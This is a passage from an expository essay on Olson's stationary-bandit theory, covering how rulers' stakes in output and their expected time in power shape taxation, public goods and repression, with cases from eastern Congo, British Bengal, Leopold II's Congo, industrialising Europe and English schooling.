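| 0.33 | 11.1 | 167 | 56% | 111 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 200 | 75% | 100 |
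| 0.70 | 49 | 240 | 91% | 72 |

With these numbers, a ruler achieves a fraction *S*(2 − *S*) of the possible gain. A share of 29 per cent is enough for half of it, and 68 per cent for nine-tenths. Other assumptions about public goods would give other thresholds. If a project is all or nothing, a ruler pays for it if his share exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, which is one third for the streetlight that costs £1,000 and is worth £3,000. Some public goods are worth so much more than they cost that a ruler with a tiny share would pay for them. Olson's main example is the replacement of violent anarchy by a minimum of order, which is why he thought even very selfish autocrats had made a great deal of civilisation possible.

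### What he takes in return

The last column of the table shows what the ruler's subjects have left after he takes his share. Output keeps rising with that share, but the subjects have the most left when he takes a quarter. When he takes half, they are no better off than they would be with no ruler and no public goods. At 70 per cent they are much worse off, although the country produces more than twice as much. An autocrat's stake in his subjects' income is the share he takes, so a larger stake leaves them a smaller share of what they earn.

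In Olson's theory, a selfish autocrat chooses the tax rate that brings in the most money, and that rate can be higher than a quarter. As the rate rises from zero, he collects more at first, but beyond some point high rates discourage work and investment so much that he collects less. Olson began his article with an Italian villager who preferred monarchy because a king owns his country and will look after it, as the owner of a house fixes bad wiring. Olson agreed that a king has a reason to maintain what he owns, but compared him to someone who owns all the housing in the country, along with everything else in it and everyone's labour, and who charges a monopolist's price for the use of any of it.

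There is also no natural limit to what an autocrat can spend. Olson thought that rulers' palaces cost societies much less than their pursuit of armies, prestige and more territory. He said that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected as much tax as they could, and that the Roman Empire eventually raised its rates at least to the point of maximum revenue. But he didn't estimate that point for any of them, so these cases illustrate his theory without testing it. A king who is always short of money may be taxing at the best rate for himself, or he may have exceeded it by mistake.

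### Rulers who also earn an income

The stake does less harm if the ruler gets it by owning part of the economy instead of taxing all of it. Olson developed this point with the economist Martin McGuire, and McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, summarises their model. A ruling group earns a fraction *F* of the country's income through its own work and property. It also sets a tax rate *t* and can keep whatever the tax brings in. Its total share of output is then

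*S = F + (1 − F)t*

A ruling group keeps all of its own earnings, because the tax it pays returns to it, and takes a fraction *t* of what everyone else earns. A pure autocrat earns nothing himself, so his *F*, the fraction of society's income that the ruler earns, is zero, and his share is the tax rate. A majority of voters in a democracy earns a good deal, which changes the tax rate it prefers.

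Olson gives an example in which the rate that maximises tax revenue is one third. At this rate, the last dollar an autocrat collects reduces national income by three dollars. A third of that lost income would have come to him in tax, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the country's income would lose the same dollar of tax plus a dollar of its own earnings, so it does better with a lower rate. Olson did not assume that voters or their leaders are kinder than autocrats.

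The table below extends this with invented numbers. In this example, each percentage point of tax reduces output by one per cent of what the country would produce untaxed, and the ruling group chooses the rate that gives it the largest total income. The table leaves out the tax needed to pay for public goods.

| Share of income the group earns, *F* | Tax rate it chooses | Output, as a share of untaxed output | What an outsider keeps of his untaxed income |
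|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (autocrat) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.40 | 17% | 83% | 69% |
| 0.50 or more | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, a group that earns half of the income takes nothing from the rest, because a tax would reduce the group's own earnings by more than it raised. McGuire and Olson called such a group a *super-encompassing interest* and proved that it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods. The second result follows from the first, because when the group takes nothing from outsiders, its share of both the cost and the benefits of public goods equals its share of income, so the amount that is best for the group is also best for everyone else.

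The most hopeful result in the theory is that a selfish group can treat others as well as it treats itself while owning much less than the whole country. The share it must own depends on how badly taxes damage the economy. If people worked just as hard at any tax rate, no group smaller than the entire population would have a selfish reason to avoid taking from the rest.

The result also depends on a group's share of income, not its size. A poor majority that earns a fifth of the national income has a weaker reason for restraint than a rich minority that earns half of it. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, says that the model treats redistribution as a question of power, not equity. A majority that taxes a few landowners to feed its children therefore counts as exploiting the landowners, which is an odd measure of whether the powerful behave well.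 McGuire also weakens one of the original conclusions. Heavy redistribution can make a country so poor that its government spends more on public works to make up part of the loss. An autocrat may therefore sometimes provide more public works than a government that takes less.

Most people who influence a modern government have a much smaller stake than McGuire and Olson's majority. According to Olson, a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, it has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby's members gain. A small party in a coalition government may have nearly as little reason to care about the cost to society.

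A super-encompassing group protects outsiders only if everyone also lives under the same tax and the same laws. McGuire considered rulers who can tax their own part of the economy and a minority or a colony at different rates, and can choose which of them gets courts, contracts and protection from theft. Such rulers can take from outsiders without taxing themselves. They still lose something if the outsiders were their customers or suppliers, but the loss may be small. He suggested that ethnic rivalry gives rulers an opportunity to discriminate in this way because it marks out an underdog. Sparta's citizens had a very large stake in Spartan agriculture, but they did not live under the rules they made for the helots.

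Rulers may hold down overall production when they profit from doing so. McGuire says so many markets fall short of the ideal because people restrict them "on purpose". A monopoly's owner would lose from a reform that enriched the country, unless the country paid him to accept it.

### When a state is worse than anarchy

In *A Model of a Predatory State*, the economists Moselle and Polak (2001) model rulers who extort taxes for their own use. Output and welfare under these rulers can be lower than under either anarchy or organised banditry, whereas Olson took it for granted that people are better off with a stationary bandit than with none.

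Public goods do not necessarily leave people better off. Rulers choose the ones that increase revenue, and these may raise the ruler's take by more than they benefit the people who use them. For example, a road might raise a village's harvest from 100 sacks to 110 but also let the tax collector arrive before the villagers can hide any grain. If the ruler's share then rises from 40 per cent to 50, the villagers keep 55 sacks instead of 60. In an earlier version of the paper, Moselle and Polak reported that even a long-lived king can leave people worse off than they would be without a state.

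Whether the conclusion applies to a real country depends on what its people would keep without the ruler. In the first table, subjects whose ruler takes 70 per cent are left with 72. The ruler leaves them worse off if they would otherwise keep all 100, but better off if roving bandits would take half. Farmers in remote hills who can hide their crops might reasonably prefer anarchy, while farmers on an open plain might welcome almost any warlord who could keep the others away.

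A ruler can also be too weak to be useful. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005) models a selfish ruler who can either consume what he takes or invest some of it in public goods. If the state is too strong, he taxes so heavily that he stifles the economy. If it is too weak, he invests little because he does not expect to be able to collect the proceeds. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel 2016) models a ruling coalition of people capable of large-scale violence. Minor changes in its assumptions produce large differences in taxes, production and welfare. Unproductive societies in the model tend to have both a large elite and high taxes, so a broader ruling group does not always tax less. Because these theories are so sensitive to their assumptions, finding out how real stationary bandits affect people requires observation.

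### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The best evidence comes from the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and many armed groups set up their own governments. One of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It had a logo and an anthem, took censuses, collected a monthly poll tax, issued mining permits and punished theft. It charged businesses 10 per cent of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

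The economist Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when such groups settle down and whether people benefit. His team reconstructed yearly histories, beginning in 1995, of 411 mines and the 239 villages that supported them, which were on average ten hours' walk away. Surveyors spent a week in each village training local history specialists, interviewing six to eight households in private and checking the accounts against one another.

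He used two sudden changes in the prices of minerals that armed groups could tax. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used a mineral called coltan, and speculation drove the daily price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors sought a safe place for their money, and by 2012 it had reached as much as six times its earlier level. The armed groups caused neither change, so he could study how they responded.

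Gold is much easier to hide than coltan. A gold miner produces a few grams a day, which he may swallow, while a coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms, which porters carry out in sacks. When the coltan price rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, mainly those near airstrips from which traders could fly the coltan out. They taxed the sacks on their way out and provided protection. When the gold price rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they sold work permits, taxed food markets and built an administration to collect the taxes.

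This is close to what Olson predicted. Armed groups went where they could collect a share of a growing income, and they protected what they taxed. They also quickly neglected what had stopped being profitable. When the coltan price rose, groups dismantled their administrations in the villages that supported the coltan mines, because taxing the mineral had become more profitable than taxing the people. The groups provided order after a good deal of fighting over who would provide it. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas.

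Protection made villagers better off under some armed rulers but not others. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by how much cattle households acquired, how many weddings a village held, and how many people moved there. Villagers can remember all of these, and most cost money. Comparing villages over time, he found that welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no armed ruler, and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units, whose members were collecting illegal taxes for themselves. Welfare did not rise under outside groups, which represented foreign ethnic interests.

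Armed groups may have picked villages that were about to prosper anyway, so he also made a comparison using a 2003 peace agreement, which led regional militias and the main outside group to withdraw from most of the places they held. The estimated benefit from militias was larger in this comparison, at 0.71 standard deviations, and there was again no reliable benefit from outside groups. He could not test the army's effect this way because the army arrived later, so that result is less certain. All the figures rely on people's memories of events up to 20 years earlier, and the withdrawals may have changed more in the villages than who taxed them.

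The difference between the groups is hard to explain by their stakes in the mines. Outside groups provided security at the mines in 62 per cent of the years they controlled them, the same share as regional militias. They collected both main kinds of mining tax less often than the militias did, although a group that collects a tax less often does not necessarily take less. Outside groups were also much more violent, and carried out 60 per cent of the 931 attacks on villages that the survey recorded. Their stake in the mines evidently gave them a reason to protect the mines, but not enough reason to stop pillaging elsewhere.

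In the published version, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) concludes that armed rulers can increase welfare "depending on their goals". In his model, a ruler cares about both revenue and the people he governs, and militias and the army care more about the people. The evidence for this is mixed. Village militias had the closest ties to the population: 93 per cent of their members shared the village chief's ethnicity, and households considered them legitimate in three-quarters of cases. But the benefit of militia rule came mostly from regional militias, which households considered legitimate only 20 per cent of the time, barely more often than outside groups. Village militias may have cared more but been too weak to protect anyone. Outside groups may also have expected to leave sooner. The Congo study is stronger evidence for Olson's account of why bandits settle down than for any single explanation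 of why some of them then benefit their subjects.

### Investors who own a slice of everything

Some investors have a stake in the whole economy without governing it. A *universal owner*, such as a big pension fund, holds shares in nearly every large company. If a fund owns 5 per cent of each company, and one of them saves $10 million by polluting a river but costs the others $30 million, the fund gains $0.5 million and loses $1.5 million. It should therefore want the pollution to stop. A fund that owns only 1 per cent of each should want the same, because its share of the gain is still equal to its share of the loss. The size of the holding affects only how much the fund will pay to prevent the damage.

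Universal ownership ties an investor's interests only to the stock market, so the fund does not count people's losses that don't affect share prices. If $25 million of the $30 million in damage falls on fishermen downstream, the pollution costs the other companies only $5 million and the fund profits from it.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, together hold large blocks of shares in most big American companies and vote them on behalf of their clients. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal, 2021) found that the three managers focused their private discussions on large emitters in which they had substantial holdings. Companies in which they owned more went on to emit less, and this association grew stronger as the managers made public commitments on environmental issues. These findings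 fit the theory of universal owners, but the managers may also have wanted to attract environmentally minded clients, and the association doesn't prove that they caused the reductions.

The legal scholars Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, gave a reason to expect much less. The shares belong to the clients, and the manager receives only a fee, a very small percentage of the money it looks after. With a fee of 0.1 per cent a year, a manager that raised the value of its clients' shares by $100 million would earn an extra $100,000 a year. Over ten years that comes to about 1 per cent of the gain, which puts the manager in roughly the position of Olson's lobby. A rival whose fund tracks the same index gets the same improvement without paying for it. Bebchuk and Hirst added that managers have private reasons to avoid confronting companies, including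 wanting to win business from them and fearing a political backlash.

In January 2025, after years of pressure from Republican officials, BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a group whose members had promised to support the goal of net zero emissions by 2050. It told clients that membership had caused confusion and exposed it to legal inquiries, and that leaving would not change how it managed their money. The initiative suspended its activities a few days later. BlackRock's clients still owned a small part of nearly everything, so they were as exposed to damage from climate change as before. But BlackRock itself faced the legal inquiries and political pressure that came with membership, and it would have received only a very small share of any benefit.

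## How long the powerful expect to stay

Even a ruler who collects a large share of society's income has little reason for restraint if he expects to lose power soon. Olson argued that an autocrat gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would bring him during his remaining time in power. If a mill is worth 100 gold pieces and yields 10 a year in tax, a king who expects to reign for thirty more years gains more by taxing it, but a king who expects to fall within five gains more by seizing it.

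### How patient a ruler must be

Game theorists usually study such choices with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two parties can either cooperate with the other or betray it. The game has four payoffs:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a party gets by betraying a partner who cooperates.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both betray.
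- *S* is what a party gets by cooperating with a partner who betrays it.

*T* is the largest payoff, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. Each party therefore does better by betraying, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If a king deals with merchants only once, he will seize their goods, and merchants who expect this will hide them.

Now suppose that they deal every year. The merchants trade openly until the king seizes their goods, and after that they hide everything for good. The king's discount factor, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much he values next year's payoff against the same payoff today. If he keeps faith he gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) to him in total. If he betrays the merchants he gets *T* this year and *P* every year afterward, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping faith is at least as good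 when

*R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)*

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)*

The numerator is what he gains from one betrayal. The denominator is that gain plus *R − P*, the amount he loses every year afterward. The payoff *S* does not appear because the merchants receive it.

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the king will not betray the merchants if next year matters at least half as much to him as this year. But a strong king may do nearly as well after relations with them break down, perhaps because he owns silver mines. If he still gets 2.8 without the merchants, the threshold rises to 0.91. If he gets 3 or more, he would betray them however patient he was, even if he expected to live forever.

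Grossman and Noh (1988), in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, link a ruling group's discount factor to its chance of surviving in power from one period to the next. The threshold can therefore be stated as an expected time in power. A ruler who survives each year with probability *δ*, and has no other reason to discount the future, has a discount factor of *δ* and can expect 1/(1 − *δ*) years in power, including the current one.

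| What the strong party gets after a breakdown, *P* | Yearly loss from a breakdown | Lowest sufficient discount factor | Years in power he must expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 or more | none | none suffices | no number is enough |

The ruler must also not know exactly when he will leave. If everyone knows that the king will abdicate in ten years, he has no reason to keep his word in the tenth, so the merchants will hide their goods that year. He then has nothing to lose by betraying them in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

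Grossman and Noh apply the idea to taxes. In their model, producers decide how much to produce for the market before the ruler sets the tax. Once the harvest is in, he would gain most that year by taking all of it, but farmers who expected this would grow nothing he could tax. Since no higher authority can hold him to a promise, farmers will believe in a moderate tax only if collecting it year after year is worth more to him than seizing everything once. Suppose, more simply than in their model, that he can take a share *t* of the crop every year, or all of it once and nothing afterward. Then he will keep his promise only if *t* is at least 1 − *δ*. The lowest tax he can credibly promise is 10 per cent if he has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, and 40 per cent if he has a 60 per cent chance.

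Competition for power can lower taxes in this model, because a ruler with rivals has to be popular, but only if the political system is otherwise stable. A ruler who is likely to lose his throne to an invader whatever he does gains little from being popular. Acemoglu describes a more hopeful arrangement, in which citizens could easily replace the government but let it collect high taxes as long as it spends enough of them on public goods. He thinks this best describes most rich democracies. The arrangement depends on trust and requires both citizens and rulers to be patient.

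### Autocrats' years in office

Nobody can directly observe how long a ruler expects to last. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) instead used the number of years he had already been in power, because established autocrats are harder to remove. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth. Olson, whose theory the paper was testing, was one of its four authors.

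They compared time in power with six measures of how secure property and contracts were, using data from 1969 to 1990. Two were ratings that private firms sold to foreign investors. The others were inflation, the black-market premium on foreign currency, bankers' ratings of government credit, and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks. The last is useful because people who distrust the courts and the government prefer to hold cash.

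After adjusting for income and calendar year, Clague and colleagues found that longer-serving autocrats did better on all six measures, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. The table gives their predictions for an autocracy in 1980 with an income of $2,500 per person.

| Measure | Autocrat in power for 2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' rating of property and contract rights (0–50) | 16.7 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
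| Government credit rating (0–100) | 37.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Share of money kept in banks | 73.4% | 74.5% | 75.1% |

These effects are modest. An extra 23 years in power added about 6 points to the credit rating, while doubling the country's income added about 12.

Some countries might have both frequent coups and bad courts for a reason unrelated to how long rulers expect to stay, so the researchers also compared different years within the same country. Five of the six measures improved significantly with an autocrat's time in power, but only one improved with a democratic leader's time in office. This fits their theory, because in a lasting democracy the courts protect property whether or not the leader expects to stay. An autocrat's ruling party or family can outlast him, and the investors' ratings rose more steeply with the group's years in power than with those of its current leader.

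The study is less convincing about cause and effect, because rulers who respect property may survive longer as a result. Clague and colleagues tried to address this problem by predicting each autocrat's time in power from his age when he took over and how long his predecessor had ruled. These facts predicted it poorly, and the results were mixed. Longer rule was still associated with lower inflation, but now also with people keeping less of their money in banks.

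The measures are also mostly about investors. A dictator who honours a foreign company's mining contract while his soldiers drive villagers off the land could score well on several of them.

van Zanden and Papaioannou, in *The Dictator Effect*, propose that dictators who stay for a long time govern worse, becoming more corrupt and doing increasing damage to growth and institutions. In the discussion paper they suggested that an ageing dictator's horizon may be shrinking. The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), relies instead on the poor information that dictators receive and on changes in their personalities. A badly informed dictator could still have a strong long-term interest in his country and fail to act on it.

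The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Clague and colleagues used a formula in which every doubling of an autocrat's time in power has the same effect, so it could not show whether an autocrat improves for ten years and then deteriorates for twenty.

### The East India Company in Bengal

An institution can last for centuries while the people who act for it stay only a few years. Dixit (2006) points out in *Predatory States and Failing States* that even supposedly absolute rulers depend on officials with interests of their own. Louis XIV had some 60,000 minor officials he could not dismiss. Paul Biya's hold on power in Cameroon looked permanent, which should have made him an efficient stationary bandit, but he had many petty bandits to satisfy.

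The English East India Company, a trading company founded in 1600, won control of Bengal with its own army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. The Company could expect to hold Bengal for a long time, but the men it sent there could not expect to stay. Three governors served between 1765 and 1772. Disease cut many careers short, and more than half of the civil servants whom the Company appointed to Bengal in the first three-quarters of the eighteenth century died there. The Company paid them small salaries and let them trade on their own account, so it made sense for a young official to make a fortune quickly and sail home. The shareholders in London could leave even more easily, by selling their shares.

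In 1769 the rains failed in Bengal, and a famine followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that it killed a third of the population, perhaps ten million people. Some modern historians think the number was far smaller. The East India Company gave little tax relief. Hastings reported that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, despite the deaths, because its officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. This was against the Company's own long-term interest, since land whose farmers had died or fled went uncultivated for years, but many of the officials who would have to deal with the consequences had not yet arrived.

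The shareholders meanwhile voted themselves a dividend of 12.5 per cent. When a credit crisis struck London in 1772, the Company could not pay its debts and asked the government to rescue it. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year and passed the Regulating Act. Several of the Act's provisions gave those running the Company more reason to think long term. It appointed a governor-general and four councillors for five years, on very large salaries, and forbade them to trade or accept presents. It also gave the Company's directors four-year terms instead of annual ones.

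The politician Edmund Burke did not think this had worked. In a speech to the House of Commons in 1783, he described the Company's young officials as "birds of prey and passage", who kept arriving in new groups and left before the people knew them. He thought that earlier Asian conquerors had soon become less fierce because they settled in the country and rose or fell with it. Olson published a similar theory 210 years later. Burke was arguing for a bill to take control away from the Company, so he had a reason to make its officials look bad. He also did not think a longer stay was enough. He led the prosecution of Hastings, who had governed for thirteen years, for extortion and other crimes. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

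Longer control changed how the British took money out of Bengal. From 1786 Lord Cornwallis raised officials' salaries and enforced the ban on private trade, and service in India gradually became a career with a pension. In 1793 he fixed the land tax permanently, hoping that landlords who could keep the proceeds of any improvement would invest in their estates. Many lost their estates instead, because the tax was high and the government sold the land of anyone who paid late. Others lived on rising rents, and their tenants had little protection. The fixed tax also meant that the government no longer received a share of any increase in the harvest, so it had less to gain from Bengal's prosperity even though it expected to stay longer.

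The famine record is mixed too. When crops failed in 1873–74 in Bihar, which was then governed from Bengal, officials imported large amounts of rice from Burma, and very few people starved. Their superiors criticised them for spending too much. In 1943, after 178 years of British rule, another famine in Bengal killed between two and three million people. Permanent officials and regular salaries ended the scramble for private fortunes, but they did not reliably give the government a reason to keep poor people alive.

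### Leopold II's two countries

King Leopold II of the Belgians had a more personal hold on a colony than any official in Calcutta. In 1885 the leading powers recognised him as sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory many times the size of Belgium, which he held personally rather than for the Belgian state. He had no parliament or elections to face there. His agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber, taking hostages and burning villages that delivered too little, and his soldiers cut off people's hands. By Olson's reasoning, he should have looked after the territory because his hold on it was so secure. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and estimates of the number who died range from about one million to more than ten million. In Belgium, where he was a constitutional king, Leopold was known for building parks and public monuments.

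The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2009) explains the contrast by the number of supporters Leopold needed. In Belgium he needed many, and the best way to keep many people happy is good policy. In the Congo he needed only a few, and he could make them rich at everyone else's expense. If a ruler divides 1,000 francs among ten officers, each gets 100. If he divides it among 10,000 voters, each gets a tenth of a franc, and he would please them more by spending the money on a drain that is worth one franc to each. *Leopold II and the selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) contrasts this account with a racial explanation. The Congo's later history gives his account some support, since Mobutu Sese Seko, who was himself Congolese, ruled the country from 1965 to 1997 with a small circle of supporters and also looted it.

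The comparison between Leopold's two countries is weaker than it looks, because he did not govern Belgium. Ministers had to sign his acts and answer for them to parliament, so much of the good policy there was theirs. He behaved well in Belgium partly because he had little opportunity to do otherwise, so his conduct there does not show what he would have chosen. Belgium also had few voters, only about 2 per cent of the population until 1893. The effect of race is also hard to separate from that of the number of supporters, because Leopold was a white king who treated white citizens and black subjects differently. Racism may help explain why nobody thought he needed the consent of the Congolese.

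Dixit objects to the general theory, in which rulers care only about office or plunder and differ only in the threats they face. He thinks history is full of rulers who valued their citizens' welfare to some extent.

Leopold also damages the argument about horizons less than he first appears to, because his ownership was more secure than his income. Wild rubber was profitable only until new plantations in Asia and elsewhere began to produce, so he had a reason to collect as much as possible before the price fell. He had also borrowed heavily from the Belgian state in 1890, on terms that let Belgium annex the Congo from 1901, and he had already left the territory to Belgium in his will. Belgium took it over in 1908, after an international campaign against the atrocities, and granted him 50 million francs. Although he was a stationary bandit, his income from rubber would not last, and he would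 not have to live with what remained of the territory.

### Rulers who block new technology

A ruler may also harm his subjects to stay in power. Clague and colleagues note that an insecure autocrat has a reason to seize property so that he can pay soldiers and allies. Dixit repeats a story that Mobutu advised another dictator never to build roads, because they would only help his enemies reach the capital.

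*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler's decision whether to adopt a new technology that would raise the country's output and cost nothing to adopt. The ruler takes a fixed share of output, so he would gain too. But the technology may also enrich his rivals, bring discontented workers together in cities, or make his methods of control less effective. After he decides, the citizens choose whether to replace him. A new ruler would always adopt the technology, so blocking it gives them a reason to remove him.

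In the model, *μ* is the advantage that incumbency gives a ruler who adopts the technology, and *γ* says how many times larger that advantage is if he blocks it. His chance of surviving is ½ + *μ* if he adopts and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he blocks, where neither can be below 0 or above 1. The last term is what the citizens could gain by replacing him. He adopts the technology if

*α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)*

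Suppose, purely for illustration, that the technology raises output by 10 per cent (*α* = 1.1) and blocking it quadruples his advantage (*γ* = 4).

| Ruler's advantage, *μ* | Chance of survival if he adopts | That chance times 1.1 | Chance of survival if he blocks | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 80% | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | Adopts |

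The ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because the citizens are likely to remove him if he doesn't. The most secure ruler adopts it because he cannot lose power either way. The ruler in between doesn't adopt it, giving up a tenth of his income to raise his chance of survival from 60 to 80 per cent. So making a ruler more secure can make him behave worse before it makes him behave better.

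Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens cannot credibly promise to pay a ruler to accept a new technology, even though the whole country would gain from it, because he could not make them pay after losing power. They also find that a ruler is more likely to block change if he has large revenues, such as feudal dues, that do not grow with technology. He is less likely to block it if the workforce is educated or if a more advanced country might invade.

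They use the model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. On a scale where Britain's level in 1900 is 100, industrial output per head rose between 1800 and 1913 from 16 to 115 in Britain and from 8 to 85 in Germany, but only from 7 to 32 in Austria-Hungary and from 6 to 20 in Russia. The British aristocracy kept much of its power as industry grew, and it did not resist industrialisation even though this lowered the value of its land. In Germany, the Prussian landowners were suspicious of railways and factories until an alliance with industrialists secured their position in the second half of the century.

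Emperor Francis I of Austria was determined to prevent another French Revolution. He feared that factories would create a revolutionary working class, and he refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". He had allowed a horse-drawn line in the 1820s, but the first major steam railway was not built until after his death in 1835. Francis kept his society poorer because he saw his interests as closely tied to its stability. Revolution came anyway in 1848, and afterward the government promoted industry.

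In Russia, officials under Tsar Nicholas I feared that industry would concentrate rebellious workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. Russia built several railway lines during his reign, from 1825 to 1855, not just one as Acemoglu and Robinson write, and Nicholas ordered the long line from St Petersburg to Moscow over the objections of most of his ministers. Still, Russia had only about 1,000 kilometres of track when he died, and none of it reached the Crimea, where Russia was losing a war to Britain and France. His successor, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. The officials' fears had some basis, since industrial workers played a large part in the revolution of 1905.

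These cases are good evidence that some rulers opposed new technology because they feared for their power, but weaker evidence that security has the effect the model predicts. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations speculative. They have no separate measure of how secure each elite was, so it is easy to infer from the British aristocracy's acceptance of railways that it felt safe.

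## Needing people, and what happens when oil or machines replace them

Francis I of Austria kept factories out because he feared the workers they would bring together. In Britain, which already had factories, owners came to want skill from their workers, which they could not easily get by force.

Anyone who needs other people's work, taxes or military service has a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps to make them healthier and better educated. Whether he also has a reason to treat them well depends on how easily he can get what he needs by force. Sparta could force helots to grow grain, and Leopold II could force villagers to gather rubber, because neither task required schooling and an overseer could see who had brought too little. Skilled work is harder to force out of people because they have to learn it first, can do it badly without anyone noticing, and can often take their skills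 to another employer. The argument that the powerful look after people because they need them is therefore strongest where wealth depends on skill. It also implies that the powerful will lose interest in people if oil wells or machines can provide the wealth instead.

### Why factory owners wanted schools

Karl Marx expected factory owners to exploit workers harder and harder until the workers overthrew them. Many later economists have explained nineteenth-century reforms as concessions by elites who feared revolution. *Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) argues instead that owners supported public schooling because it raised their profits.

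Their theory makes three assumptions. Skilled workers make machines more profitable. Each extra year of schooling adds less to a person's skill than the year before, so a given sum produces more skill when spread across many children's schooling. Poor parents cannot borrow against their children's future wages, so they take their children out of school too early unless someone else pays.

No single employer wanted to pay for schools, because the children he educated could go and work for his competitors. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that if manufacturers set up schools, "they would be doing it in order that others may reap the benefit". This is the problem of the ten households and the streetlight, and employers like Kitson wanted the government to solve it.

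The model shows when owners start to want schools. Capital earns a share *α* of output and workers earn the rest. If each worker uses capital worth *k*, another pound of capital per worker raises output by a fraction *α/k*. If the first pound of schooling raises a worker's skill by a fraction *γ*, it raises output by (1 − *α*)*γ*. The pound does more good in a school than in a machine when

*k > α/((1 − α)γ)*

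Since owners receive a fixed share of output, whatever raises output most also raises their profits most. Suppose that capital earns 40 per cent of output and that the first pound of schooling adds 1 per cent to a worker's skill. Owners will want schools once each worker uses more than £67 of capital. Below that level they would rather buy machines, but each new machine adds less to output than the last, until teaching workers to use them becomes the better investment. Wages rise too, so in the model workers and owners both support the schools.

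Galor and Moav think England followed this path. In 1841 only 4.9 per cent of male workers had jobs that strictly required them to read, and the state spent almost nothing on teaching them. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers dominated only 10 of the 90 classes, and one juror reported a general opinion that rival countries had good industrial education while England had none. The Education Act of 1870 made the government responsible for providing elementary schools everywhere. W. E. Forster, the minister in charge, told the Commons that industrial prosperity depended on acting quickly. The proportion of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 25 per cent in 1870 to 74 per cent in 1900.

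Galor and Moav conclude that workers could not have imposed the 1870 Education Act on their employers, because they did not form a majority of voters in most industrial counties until 1884. But the 1867 Reform Act had nearly doubled the electorate and given the vote to many working men in the towns, which gave politicians another reason to care about schools. Robert Lowe, who had opposed that reform, said right afterward that the country's future masters would have to learn their letters.

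The international evidence also casts doubt on the idea that rulers and owners pay for schools only when they need skilled workers. Prussia made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century, long before it had much industry, mainly to unify the state. It enforced the rule poorly, partly because landlords were hard to tax. In the United States, local communities paid for schools. Employers had little reason to help, since workers could move to another county, yet 89 per cent of white Americans could read by 1870. Several southern states had made it a crime to teach slaves to read, even though planters depended heavily on their labour.

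Industry may also have needed skilled workers before owners acted on that need. *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England* (de Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis, 2026) presents evidence that schools were already helping industry in its early decades by making it easier to enter apprenticeships in skilled trades. This doesn't necessarily contradict Galor and Moav, because the gain came from highly skilled people, and an industry that depends on a small number of excellent mechanics has no strong reason to educate everyone.

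### The vote of 1902

Galor and Moav tested their theory on the Education Act of 1902, often called the Balfour Act, which consolidated the national school system and created state secondary schools. They expected MPs from counties with more skilled employment to support the Act. The table gives the final vote. They counted an MP as abstaining if the official lists did not name him, so the last column includes MPs who were absent.

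| Party | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 155 | 3 | 94 |
| Unionist (allied with the Conservatives) | 43 | 0 | 26 |
| Liberal | 19 | 98 | 92 |
| Other | 4 | 14 | 14 |

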